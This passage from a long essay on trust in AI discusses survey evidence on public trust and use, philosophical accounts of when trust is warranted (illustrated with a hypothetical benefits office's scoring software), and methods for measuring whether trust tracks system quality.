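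Members of the public expect safeguards to affect them more than this. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. On average, 83% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as accuracy monitoring or clear accountability for errors. Assurance by an independent third party, on which both British roadmaps rely, came last at 74%. But respondents were predicting how they would react to a safeguard the question had just described. Outside a survey they would first have to find out that it existed, and most did not know of any law or government policy that applied to AI.

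### Trust carried over from institutions

People who cannot inspect a system may judge it by the organisation behind it. Kennedy's participants trusted an algorithm from a prestigious university more than one from a private company. In a statistical model of their survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. This measure combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in governments, companies, universities and healthcare organisations to use it in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks.

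These are associations, as Gillespie and colleagues say, and the largest may look stronger than it is because asking about confidence in institutions "to develop and use AI" is already close to asking about trust in AI. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the average view of whether the law was adequate did not change over two years, but trust in AI fell. Opinions of the law therefore cannot explain the fall, though confidence in the institutions might.

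Flanders and Nungsari used newer data, provisional results from the World Values Survey covering 40,960 people in 24 national samples. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, a broader question than whether to trust it. The best predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology. Trust in particular institutions mattered only in some countries and social groups.

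Flanders and Nungsari suggest two ways in which trust in institutions could affect opinions of AI. On the "stewardship" route, people favour AI because they think legitimate institutions can govern it. On the "substitution" route, people favour it because they distrust the humans it might replace. Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar's 2024 study of online content moderation, which found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI under some conditions. The World Values Survey cannot show which route people took, because it had no question about whether they wanted AI to replace any particular institution.

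The reason for rising trust in AI matters to a government that treats the rise as good news. Citizens may trust AI more because they think the regulator is competent, or because they have lost faith in government officials. Neither reason depends on how well a particular system works. If the regulator then failed, trust based on its competence ought to fall, while trust based on disillusionment with officials might rise.

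An institution can also lose trust by adopting AI. In an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, one of the nine in the review by Laux and colleagues, Americans trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one. They were also less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithmic judge, even though they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper.

### Trust and use in surveys

Gillespie and colleagues collected their data online between November 2024 and January 2025, from about a thousand people in each country. They asked "How willing are you to trust AI", naming a type of application, and 46% were willing. They also asked "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?", and 66% did so at least every few months. So at least one person in five used AI regularly but was not willing to trust it.

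People who trusted AI more tended to use it more. The correlation was 0.48, so differences in trust statistically account for just under a quarter of the differences in use. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may come to trust a tool because they found it helpful. Countries with high trust, such as India and Nigeria, also had high use, but there were exceptions. Finland had the lowest trust of the 47 countries, at 25%, but 55% of Finns used AI regularly. In Hungary, just over half were willing to trust AI, and 50% used it regularly.

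Trust and use have diverged over time. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked American adults how often they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI" and what they had used AI tools for. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives answers to the question "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?", including those of 1,090 American adults in the latest round.

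| Measure | Where | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 17 countries | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 17 countries | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) |
| Employees who use AI at work, however rarely | 17 countries | 54% (2022) | 67% (2024) |
| Think they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | United States | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
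| Have used AI to research a topic | United States | 37% (April 2025) | 51% (March 2026) |
| Use AI daily in personal life | United States | 14% (April 2025) | 21% (November 2025) |

These figures rule out the claim that AI use could not grow much until trust recovered, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that use would have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. Suppose half of a population trusts AI, and 80% of those people use it, compared with 40% of the rest. Overall use is then 60%. Two years later the tools are better and easier to get, so 90% of those who trust AI use it and 60% of the rest do, but only 40% of the population still trusts it. Use has risen to 72%, but it would have reached 75% if trust had stayed at half. In this invented example, the fall in trust holds back adoption by three percentage points, while the improvement in tools adds far more.

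Something like this may have happened. Gillespie's team ran their earlier survey just before the release of ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser use a capable AI system for free.

The reasons people give for not using AI also suggest that distrust is a minor obstacle, at least at work. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI in their jobs, 58% said that the tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, and 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said that they did not trust them. Another 19% preferred to work without AI. Some of them may distrust it, but even if all of them did, the total would be only about 8% of all employees. Distrust was a more common reason in several rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, where 15–20% of those who never used AI at work gave it.

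Individuals, too, can behave in ways that do not match their attitudes. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes are high or new technology makes them anxious. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their minds about equally in response to either.

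The chain's last step, from use to benefits, has some support. Gillespie and colleagues found that 73% of people had experienced or seen benefits from AI. But 66% of the employees who used it admitted relying on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. More use helps only if the systems are good enough or their users are careful enough. The same applies to the radiologists who follow a tool without knowing how often it is right.

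### Use that people did not choose

Adoption is evidence of trust only if people could have refused. Gillespie and colleagues counted only intentional use, which leaves out AI that runs unnoticed in email filters and search engines. But employees may use AI intentionally because a manager requires it, and Duenser and Douglas point out that people may have to work with technology from developers they distrust.

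The survey gives some idea of how much AI use at work is voluntary. Of the employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both, so much of the growth in use at work probably came from people who found the tools themselves. But 48% worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, so some may have felt they had little choice.

Other people use AI without knowing it. Nine in ten respondents used social media, but nearly half of the whole sample did not know that it relies on AI. Users who did not know this could not have decided to trust the AI.

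In public services, an authority often decides whether to use AI. Laux and colleagues note that citizens may have to use and pay for a service whether or not they want AI involved in it, and that their consent means little if they have no alternative. If a tax office replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot, every caller would use it, whatever they thought of it. Officials and managers could achieve the rapid adoption that the White Paper wanted in healthcare and transport without persuading patients or passengers. Using such a service does not necessarily create trust either. Another of the nine studies surveyed Chinese citizens who had just used a tax office's voice robot, "Tax Baby", and found no significant relationship between using it and trusting the government.

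People have to use a compulsory service even if they distrust it, so an official who looked only at the number of users would miss the problem. Distrust will show up elsewhere, if at all. Laux and colleagues warn that when people trust an institution less, they may support it less and be less willing to comply with it, which can make it work worse.

### What a survey of trust can and cannot show

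A survey that asks people whether they trust a system does not show whether the system deserves their trust. Suppose 100 people answer, half of whom use a good tool and half a bad one. The result would be 50% whether only the users of the good tool trust their tool or only the users of the bad tool do.

Naming the type of AI helps only a little. Gillespie and colleagues found that 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in human resources, but "healthcare AI" includes diagnostic tools of every quality. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 49% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information "only some of the time". That answer could be right for someone who asks a chatbot about obscure points of law, and too cautious for someone who asks it to check spelling. Questionnaires with several items also often combine questions about whether people trust a system with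 questions about whether it is reliable, as Everett and colleagues note, so a single score mixes an attitude with a judgement of quality.

For the same reason, nobody can tell from the surveys whether the recent fall in trust is good or bad. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees encountered errors and invented facts in generative AI output, which prompted a "healthy recalibration". This is plausible, but the recalibration would be healthy only if trust fell most in the systems that erred most, and the survey did not compare systems. Many systems also became more capable between 2022 and 2024, so people may instead have become too cautious. The two surveys may also have measured opinions of different things, since people associated "AI" with different products before and after ChatGPT.

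A defender of these surveys could concede all this but argue that they also measure legitimacy, meaning whether people accept how others develop and govern AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 5% of Americans said the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, and 47% said they did not, up from 37% a year earlier. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), only 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. In a democracy, such opinions matter even if AI systems work well, especially where people cannot opt out of them.

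Surveys also reach people officials would not otherwise hear from. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found that governments' public consultations on AI drew 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Academics wrote more than half of the Colombian comments. A survey of a thousand people chosen to match the population is a much better guide to public opinion.

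Surveys can also reveal where good systems go unused, provided that someone has tested the systems separately and the survey asks people for their reasons. Officials should not always try to correct low trust in a good system because, as Laux and colleagues note, groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt credentials that others accept. Suppose the hospital's tool had done well in trials but the radiologists at one site hardly ever opened it. They might doubt the trials, or never have learned to use the tool, or have noticed that it misread scans from their make of machine. Training would solve the second problem, while the third would be a fault that the trials had missed.

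## Philosophical accounts of when trust is warranted

Judging whether people are right to trust an AI system requires a view of what makes trust appropriate. Philosophers have developed several, mostly for trust between people. They disagree about what trust adds to reliance, which *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) calls the "extra factor". The disagreement matters in practice because a public body can deserve trust on one account but not on another.

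### A benefits office and its scoring software

A hypothetical city office that pays housing support uses software that gives every claim a risk score, pays the low-scoring claims at once, and holds the others until a caseworker has investigated them. Out of every 1,000 valid claims, the software wrongly holds 20, whereas caseworkers who sorted claims by hand wrongly held 60. Of those 20 claims, 11 come from the 100 claimants who have moved home in the past year and nine from the other 900, so the error rate is 11% for recent movers and 1% for everyone else.

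The office's director cares more about the budget than about claimants, and avoids mistakes mainly because a regulator fines the office whenever it keeps a valid claim waiting for more than four weeks. The office's website promises that a caseworker will look at every held claim within ten days, but this takes about three weeks. The website also gives the overall error rate of 2% but leaves out the 11%.

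### Goodwill, interests and commitments

In 1986 Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to rely on their "good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, 2025). Karen Jones added in 1996 that a person who trusts expects the other to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on them". *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to treat them well, but they do not trust him. The director of the benefits office resembles this employer, so on this account claimants may rely on the office but should not trust it, however accurate the software is.

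To show that the office deserved trust in this sense, an official would have to establish its motives, which no auditor can inspect. The best available evidence is how staff behave when no penalty applies, for instance whether they phone a claimant whose form is missing a page or reject the form. Simon Blackburn doubted that trust requires so much, noting that people are often content to trust others whose psychology they know little about. A claimant whose rent is due on Friday may not care why the office pays her on time, but she would have reason to care if the city abolished the fines, because the director would probably stop being careful.

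Russell Hardin held that trusting someone requires believing that one's own interests are "encapsulated" in theirs. The office must therefore have its own reason to look after the claimant's interests. The fines provide one, but the office loses money only after four weeks, so they give a claimant reason to trust it to release a valid claim by then, but not sooner. Hardin thought that such reasons typically come from wanting a relationship to continue, as a shopkeeper wants customers to return. A benefits office has little need to worry about losing claimants, since they cannot go elsewhere.

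An official applying Hardin's condition would look at the contracts, targets and penalties around the software to see who gains and who loses from each kind of mistake. If the vendor earned a share of whatever the office saved by refusing claims, its interests would conflict directly with the claimants'. Hardin's condition is more practical than Baier's because contracts are easier to inspect than motives. Of the seven requirements that the EU's expert group set, only accountability comes close to Hardin's condition.

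Katherine Hawley thought that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment, whatever the trusted person's motive for keeping it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a woman who gets used to eating the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities. She relies on him but does not trust him, because he has made no commitment. If they had an understanding about eating together, she could fairly feel betrayed on a day he brought no food.

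The office does worst on speed by Hawley's standard. It has promised ten days and takes three weeks, so a claimant should distrust it on that point. For Hawley, distrusting the office means believing that it has made a commitment but not relying on it to keep that commitment. She held that being trustworthy means avoiding commitments that one will not fulfil. Awkwardly, the office could do that by deleting the promise from its website, which would leave claimants waiting just as long. Her answer was that people also take on commitments through their roles. An office whose job is to pay housing support has arguably committed itself to paying eligible claimants within a reasonable time, whatever its website says. An official using this account would list all the office's commitments, including those that come with its role, and compare them with its record.

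### Competence and the habit of not questioning

Under O'Neill's requirements of competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matter, whether trust is warranted depends on the claimant. The software is competent at sorting claims from people who have not moved recently, but much less so for recent movers. The office reliably takes three weeks. It was less than honest in publishing the 2% figure and omitting the 11%, so nobody should accept what its website says without checking. To meet O'Neill's conditions, an official would need evidence about each task and each group of claimants, in a form that claimants could use.

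In a passage that Ryan quotes, O'Neill wrote that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about reliability, but need not agree about whether to trust. A claimant with savings might accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of a three-week delay, while another who could lose her flat might not. Any authority would therefore find it hard to set one correct level of trust for a whole population, even if everybody knew the system's error rate.

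C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an attitude of not questioning. *Caveat usor* (2023), which applies this idea to AI, explains that people who trust in this sense stop asking whether a person or object is performing its function. A claimant who submits her form and thinks no more about it trusts both the software and the office, whether or not anyone there wishes her well.

This account defines trust but leaves open when trust is warranted. One natural condition is that people may stop questioning when more questions would gain them little. A claimant who has not moved has a 1% chance of a wrongful hold and can reasonably forget about her claim, but one who has recently moved should call the office. An official would have to decide who keeps questioning after claimants stop, and what should prompt claimants to start again. *Caveat usor* is more cautious and recommends against blindly trusting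 any AI system, however well designed, because trusting is always risky.

| Account | Trust is well placed if | What an official would have to establish | Verdict on the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and Jones | The trusted party acts from goodwill towards those who count on it | How staff treat claimants when no penalty applies | Rely on it, but do not trust it |
| Hardin | Its own interests include theirs | Who gains and loses from each kind of mistake | Trust it to release valid claims within four weeks |
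| Hawley | It has made a commitment and can meet it | Its commitments and its record of keeping them | Distrust the promise of ten days |
| O'Neill | It is competent, honest and reliable in the matter | Evidence for each task and group that claimants can use | Trust the sorting unless you have moved; doubt the website |
| Nguyen, with the added condition | More questions would gain little | Who keeps checking, and when users should start again | Settled claimants may stop asking; recent movers should not |

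The office does not fully satisfy any of these accounts, and they point to different remedies: a director who cares about claimants, fines that start sooner, more caseworkers, an honest website or an outside checker. Better software would help with only some of these. The accounts also bear on the causal definition of warranted trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, because they differ on which changes should affect people's trust. If the city abolished the fines tomorrow, a claimant who followed Hardin would trust the office less at once, while one who followed O'Neill could wait for evidence that its work had got worse.

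### Can people trust a machine?

Baier, Hardin and Hawley were writing about trust in people and institutions. Some philosophers conclude that a machine cannot be an object of trust, so the phrase "trustworthy AI" is confused. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" in the week the Commission presented them. He wrote that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)", in extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

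Ryan argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. On every account of trust, one party has confidence in another to do something, believes the other competent to do it, and is vulnerable if the other fails. An AI system can be the other party under these conditions. But accounts based on goodwill or obligation also imply that the person who trusts could be betrayed, and people feel disappointed, not betrayed, when a lift breaks down or a dog tears up a couch. Ryan cites the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagined a robot driver that will not jump a red light while his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani admitted that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software prevented it from doing anything else. Ryan adds that an AI system feels nothing for the people who rely on it and that nobody can hold it morally responsible. On the remaining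 account, which he calls "rational", trust is only a prediction that the other party will perform. AI systems can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust.

That final step is the most open to question. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan's approach applies expectations about trust between people to a very different setting without showing that they are appropriate there. Ryan could reply that something has to distinguish trust from reliance, and that anyone who drops goodwill and responsibility needs to propose something else that does.

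The disagreement is largely about the word "trust". Ryan accepts that software can be good or bad at its job, and an official could restate most sensible rules about warranted trust in software in his terms by replacing "trust" with "reliance". *Making Trust Safe for AI?* accordingly treats the dispute as a question of conceptual engineering, namely whether people should extend the concept of trust to machines, given what they want to use the concept for. They may, for example, want to keep trust distinct from reliance.

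Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Some philosophers hold that when a system learns and acts independently, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. Ryan finds it absurd that a carmaker could avoid responsibility for a crash on those grounds. He says that users of an auction site such as eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff.

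Metzinger cannot have meant his version so strictly, since in the same commentary he warns of an "untrustworthy corporation or government" with good AI. Jones had already counted firms and government bodies among the things people can trust. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* gives a reason for including them. Trust helps people overcome their vulnerability, but only if those they trust can respond to that trust. Institutions can respond in this way, unlike narrow AI. For example, an office that learns how many tenants depend on it may hire more caseworkers, but its software will keep scoring claims as before.

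Ryan also confines his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and in 2020 he considered general AI speculative. Today's general-purpose models do not fit that description, but his argument depends on feeling and responsibility, and a system does not gain either by performing a wider range of tasks. Jones is more open than Ryan to the possibility of trusting artificial agents, writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

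### Replies that look for a middle way

Defenders of "trustworthy AI" have tried to place AI somewhere between a moral agent and a mere tool. Giacomo Zanotti and his co-authors think the debate has reached a stalemate because accounts based on motives make the phrase nonsensical, while those based on expected performance don't clearly distinguish trustworthy AI from reliable AI. They propose to start from the notion's purpose, which in European policy is to guide the ethical design and use of AI. On their view, trust in AI is related to trust in people but distinct from it, and a system's trustworthiness depends on the values that shape its design and use. For example, a benefits office that uses AI to detect fraud has to decide how many valid claims it will hold up to catch one fraudulent claim, and no measure of accuracy can settle that choice.

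*Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (2024) traces the charge that talk of trustworthy AI is nonsense to two unwarranted assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether talk of trust in AI is literal. Rejecting either one is enough to answer the charge.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp give a more exact account, in which being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions. It may get a function from its designer's intentions or from a history of success, as when people keep making knives because knives have cut well. If the two conflict, the function based on past success takes precedence. This explains why a cancer-detection tool that cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours is untrustworthy even if it works exactly as its designer specified. Simion and Kelp also use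 their account to explain why lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, which usually come without a rationale, so often include properties such as safety and explainability.

But a critic of their account points out that a system's function may work against the person who has to trust it. If the benefits office had bought its software to discourage people from claiming, and the software did so dependably, the software would meet the obligations that came from its function, but claimants would still be foolish to trust it. The critic would instead derive the obligations from the norms that ought to govern the system's role in a social practice, which here is paying support to people who qualify. This gives the right answer, but only by asking what the office owes its claimants.

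Durán and Pozzi attribute much of the difficulty of applying the concept of trust to AI to philosophers' use of human terms, such as betrayal and intention, to describe it. An account that explicitly included AI might avoid this difficulty, although they see notable shortcomings in the existing ones. Some philosophers attribute minimal agency to AI systems, and others say that people trust a system when they rely on it without monitoring it. Philip Nickel understands trust as granting a system discretion, and holds its designers responsible for meeting the expectations that come with it. Margit Sutrop thinks that people who seem to trust a system really trust its designers and developers.

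*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) gives the account that best fits the benefits office. It limits trustworthiness to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, and treats each system as part of the institution that uses it. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. If an office delays a woman's rent money because she changed address, and she moved to escape a violent partner, it has failed to respond to a morally important fact, even if its average results are good. The software may have no data on why she moved, but a caseworker can ask her.

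These replies give "trustworthy AI" a meaning. The ones that give plausible verdicts on the benefits office do so by considering the people who designed the software or use it, which concedes much of what Ryan wanted.

### The system or the organisation behind it

Angel's objection to treating trustworthiness as a property of the AI system is partly historical. Privacy scholars wanted companies that handle personal data to owe their users duties of loyalty, and online platforms policed themselves through "Trust & Safety" teams. In both fields, the object of trust was an organisation with a legal identity, on which lawmakers could place obligations. AI policymakers made the system the object of trust instead, and in Angel's view this led them to overlook power and vulnerability, two of the three defining features of a trust relationship.

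An assessor might certify the benefits software as accurate, secure and easy to explain. Towards the end of the financial year, the director lowers the score at which the office holds a claim, to push some payments into the next budget. The software ranks claims as before, but the number of valid claims on hold rises from 20 to 50 in every thousand. The certificate is still true of the software, but claimants are worse off because of a decision that the assessor never examined and only the office could make.

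*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) observes that organisations deploy many AI systems where users have limited choice, voice or recourse, and proposes treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates. These systems can also affect how much the more powerful party trusts the weaker one. Durán and Pozzi give the example of NarxCare, a set of algorithms widely used in the United States to score patients' risk of misusing opioids, which can lead doctors to doubt what patients tell them. A high score from a benefits office's software can likewise lead caseworkers to doubt claimants. An official who asks only whether the public trusts the software will miss this effect.

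Angel is also concerned with larger-scale power, including the market, cultural and political power of AI companies, and lists monopoly, the manipulation of citizens and the destabilisation of democracy among the things people are vulnerable to. A company could contribute to all of these even if its systems passed every technical test.

This is a strong objection to documents that address only the AI system. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes that frameworks for trustworthy AI still focus on system requirements, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) finds no explicit policy goal in the AI Act for human trust, whether in people or in institutions. The objection applies less to CDEI's roadmap, which covers the organisations behind AI systems, and to the American memorandum M-25-21, which puts its duties on federal agencies. The phrase "trustworthy AI" can also be read charitably. *Trustworthy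 artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public views of an AI tool for use during childbirth, suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to those who made and deployed it.

However, a charitable reader cannot hold anyone to account, so naming the responsible party is safer. Officials could certify the software as reliable for a stated task and say separately that the office must answer for how it sets the threshold and how quickly it deals with held claims. This would keep the advantages of technical standards. Angel would want officials to go further. Critics objected that the duties of loyalty made corporate power look legitimate, and Angel accepts the criticism. The Article therefore calls for attention to the wider system of institutions and incentives within which companies build and sell AI.

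### Whether policy should aim at trust

Even if a document names the right party, its writers still have to decide whether to seek people's trust in that party or its systems. Zanotti's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025) opposes making trust the goal. This is consistent with the earlier defence of "trustworthy AI", since a system can deserve trust without being trusted. Zanotti argues that trust depends on contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with a system's quality, and that some common ways of fostering it are ethically questionable. Trust may also lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are considerable and often largely unknown.

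Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, argue more narrowly against maximising trust regardless of performance. They complain that researchers who study citizens' attitudes are mainly interested in acceptance and use, and so propose many ways to raise trust, often without considering whether the systems deserve it. They favour some "healthy skepticism" but not general distrust, which they think can undermine the legitimacy and effectiveness of public governance.

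One reply is that distrust of good systems leads to financial loss and deaths. If the office's caseworkers ignored the scores and went back to sorting by hand, 40 more people in every thousand with valid claims would wait for their rent money. In a hospital, distrust could lead staff to miss a tumour.

This is a fair objection to Zanotti, because a trustworthy system does no good if nobody uses it. But the benefit comes from use, and the office could get caseworkers to use the scores by instructing them to. Trust matters more where people can choose not to take part, as when tenants who fear the software never apply. Even in such cases, the argument justifies trust only in systems that someone has shown to be good, and Busuioc and Maggetti could accept that without changing their position.

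The point that nobody can check everything is harder to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people would know very little if they could not trust others for information. Too much checking can also destroy trust. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and the encyclopedia describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows them the whole way. If trust rules out close monitoring, Zanotti has reason to fear trust where nobody knows the risks.

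The danger is much smaller if someone else does the checking. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a year. If every claimant spent an hour examining how the office handled her claim, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, and none of them could discover the higher error rate for recent movers, because each would see only one case. An auditor who spent three hours on each of 200 valid claims, half of them from recent movers, would need 600 hours and could expect to find about eleven wrongful holds among the movers and one among the rest. If the office then corrected the fault, claimants would have a good reason to stop asking questions.

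Zanotti's argument therefore reduces to the condition that one person's trust must not end everybody's monitoring. This condition is hard to apply to caseworkers, who use the software and are also best placed to catch its mistakes. A claimant may forget about her form, but a caseworker who trusts the scores in Nguyen's sense no longer checks them, which is part of her job.

Trust can also make people more trustworthy, which would be a reason to give it before all the evidence is in. Therapeutic trust is given in this hope, which fits Jones's account that a trustworthy person responds to knowing that others are counting on her. This reason doesn't apply to the software or to the hospital's diagnostic tool. Caseworkers might take more care over a claim if they knew that a family was depending on them, but they would be responding to the family, not to a rise in trust in a national poll.

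Therapeutic trust also suits people who can withstand a loss. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance first, which is compatible with trust according to the encyclopedia, whereas a tenant who trusts the office too soon may lose her home. The office can take the risk more easily than she can. It could pay recent movers at once and investigate afterwards, though it would make some fraudulent payments and might not recover them.

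## Measuring whether trust fits the system

A radiologist may trust a good tool to the right degree by luck, so the level of trust alone cannot show whether the trust is warranted. Anyone who makes warranted trust a goal therefore needs a way to test whether trust depends on the tool's quality. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg, proposed such a test and also gave the causal definition of warranted trust. Most later researchers have used measures that are easier to apply but cover narrower questions.

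### Contracts and the manipulation test

Jacovi and his co-authors hold that people always trust a system to do something in particular. They call this a contract, drawing partly on Hawley's account of commitment. The contract may be that the system answers correctly, keeps data private or treats groups equally. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk of being wrong. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

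Jacovi and his co-authors conclude that, even when the contract is simply to answer correctly, trusting a model depends on being able to see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time. If its errors are random, it is no more useful to a loan officer than a coin toss. If it is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others, and the officer knows which, she can trust it on the first groups even though its overall accuracy is the same.

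Their test has three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change its real quality, for instance by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more trust changes when a system's quality changes, the more of it was warranted. If a hospital replaced its radiologists' tool with a worse one that had the same interface, and their average confidence fell from 8 to 5 out of 10, they must have been responding at least partly to its quality. If their confidence stayed at 8, it was based on something other than the tool's quality.

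A larger change in trust does not always mean a better fit, however. If one extra mistake in a thousand scans made a radiologist's confidence fall from 8 to 1, her trust would change more than that of a colleague who reacted in proportion, but it would fit the tool less well. The test measures whether trust responds to quality. Checking whether trust is also at the right level requires comparing it with the tool's record.

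The test is also hard to run, because researchers need control over the system and must give people enough cases to notice the change. A hospital could not deliberately worsen a tool that its radiologists were using on patients. It could run the test on old scans with known biopsy results, but then nobody would be at risk, and Jacovi and his co-authors hold that trust requires risk. People must believe that an outcome bad for them is a real possibility. By this standard, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and his co-authors examined a well-known collection of language datasets and found only two or three whose tasks involved enough effort for the user and serious enough consequences.

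Researchers can measure trust by having people risk a small amount of money. In the trust game that *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes, each participant had 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and could send any number of them to an AI system. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent 40 points and got 50 back would finish with 110, while someone who sent 40 and got nothing back would finish with 60. The number of points sent measures how much a participant trusted the AI when something was at stake, but it does not show whether the AI deserved that trust.

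Trust can be unwarranted even if the system never fails the person who trusts it. Jacovi and his co-authors point out that a large development budget may produce both a polished interface and an accurate model, so a buyer who judges by the interface will often be right. Calling a busy buyer's trust unwarranted seems harsh, since a cue that usually accompanies quality is better than none, but the cue becomes unreliable once vendors learn to spend their money on the interface instead of the model.

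The definition also does not cover trust in the people behind a system. Jacovi and his co-authors treat trust in a developer as trust between people, which depends on intentions and chance as well as capability, and they consider it ill-defined to ask whether such trust is warranted. Their test therefore cannot be used to judge whether radiologists are right to trust the vendor to produce a good next version.

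### What questionnaires can show

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. The most common one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated machines, has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each from 1 to 7. Researchers often reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average all 12 into a single trust score.

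Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, checked whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two staged videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 was more than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. On the seven positive statements, the working chatbot scored 4.57 on average and the failing one 2.00. The working car scored 4.10 and the failing one 2.06.

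The single score fitted the answers poorly, and Scharowski and his co-authors recommend separate scores for trust and distrust. A middling score could come from someone who distrusts a system or from someone who knows nothing about it. It could also come from a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but double-checks its scientific references, which may be the right attitude. The researchers acknowledge that the negative wording of the distrust statements may have contributed to the split between trust and distrust.

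McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, came closer to the manipulation test. They gave 270 people a short description of a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant for choosing phone plans, and randomly assigned whether the described system had performed well or badly. Trust in the phone-plan assistant averaged 5.03 if its last recommendation had turned out well and 3.38 if it had not, and the differences for the other two systems were similar. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version of the questionnaire, which would make it easier to measure trust repeatedly.

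Both experiments show that people's trust responds to a system's quality when they can see it. But the researchers told or showed participants that the system had failed. Radiologists whose vendor had shipped a faulty update would first have to discover the fault, which is much harder. Neither experiment measured a person's trust in one system before and after that system changed.

Questionnaires also don't reliably predict behaviour. In the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the differences in people's *intentions* to follow the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and how often people actually followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the differences in that behaviour. In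 interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for shallow reasoning, invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, partly because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. People show good judgement when their trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and their actions suit the risk.

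### Answer, advice, second answer

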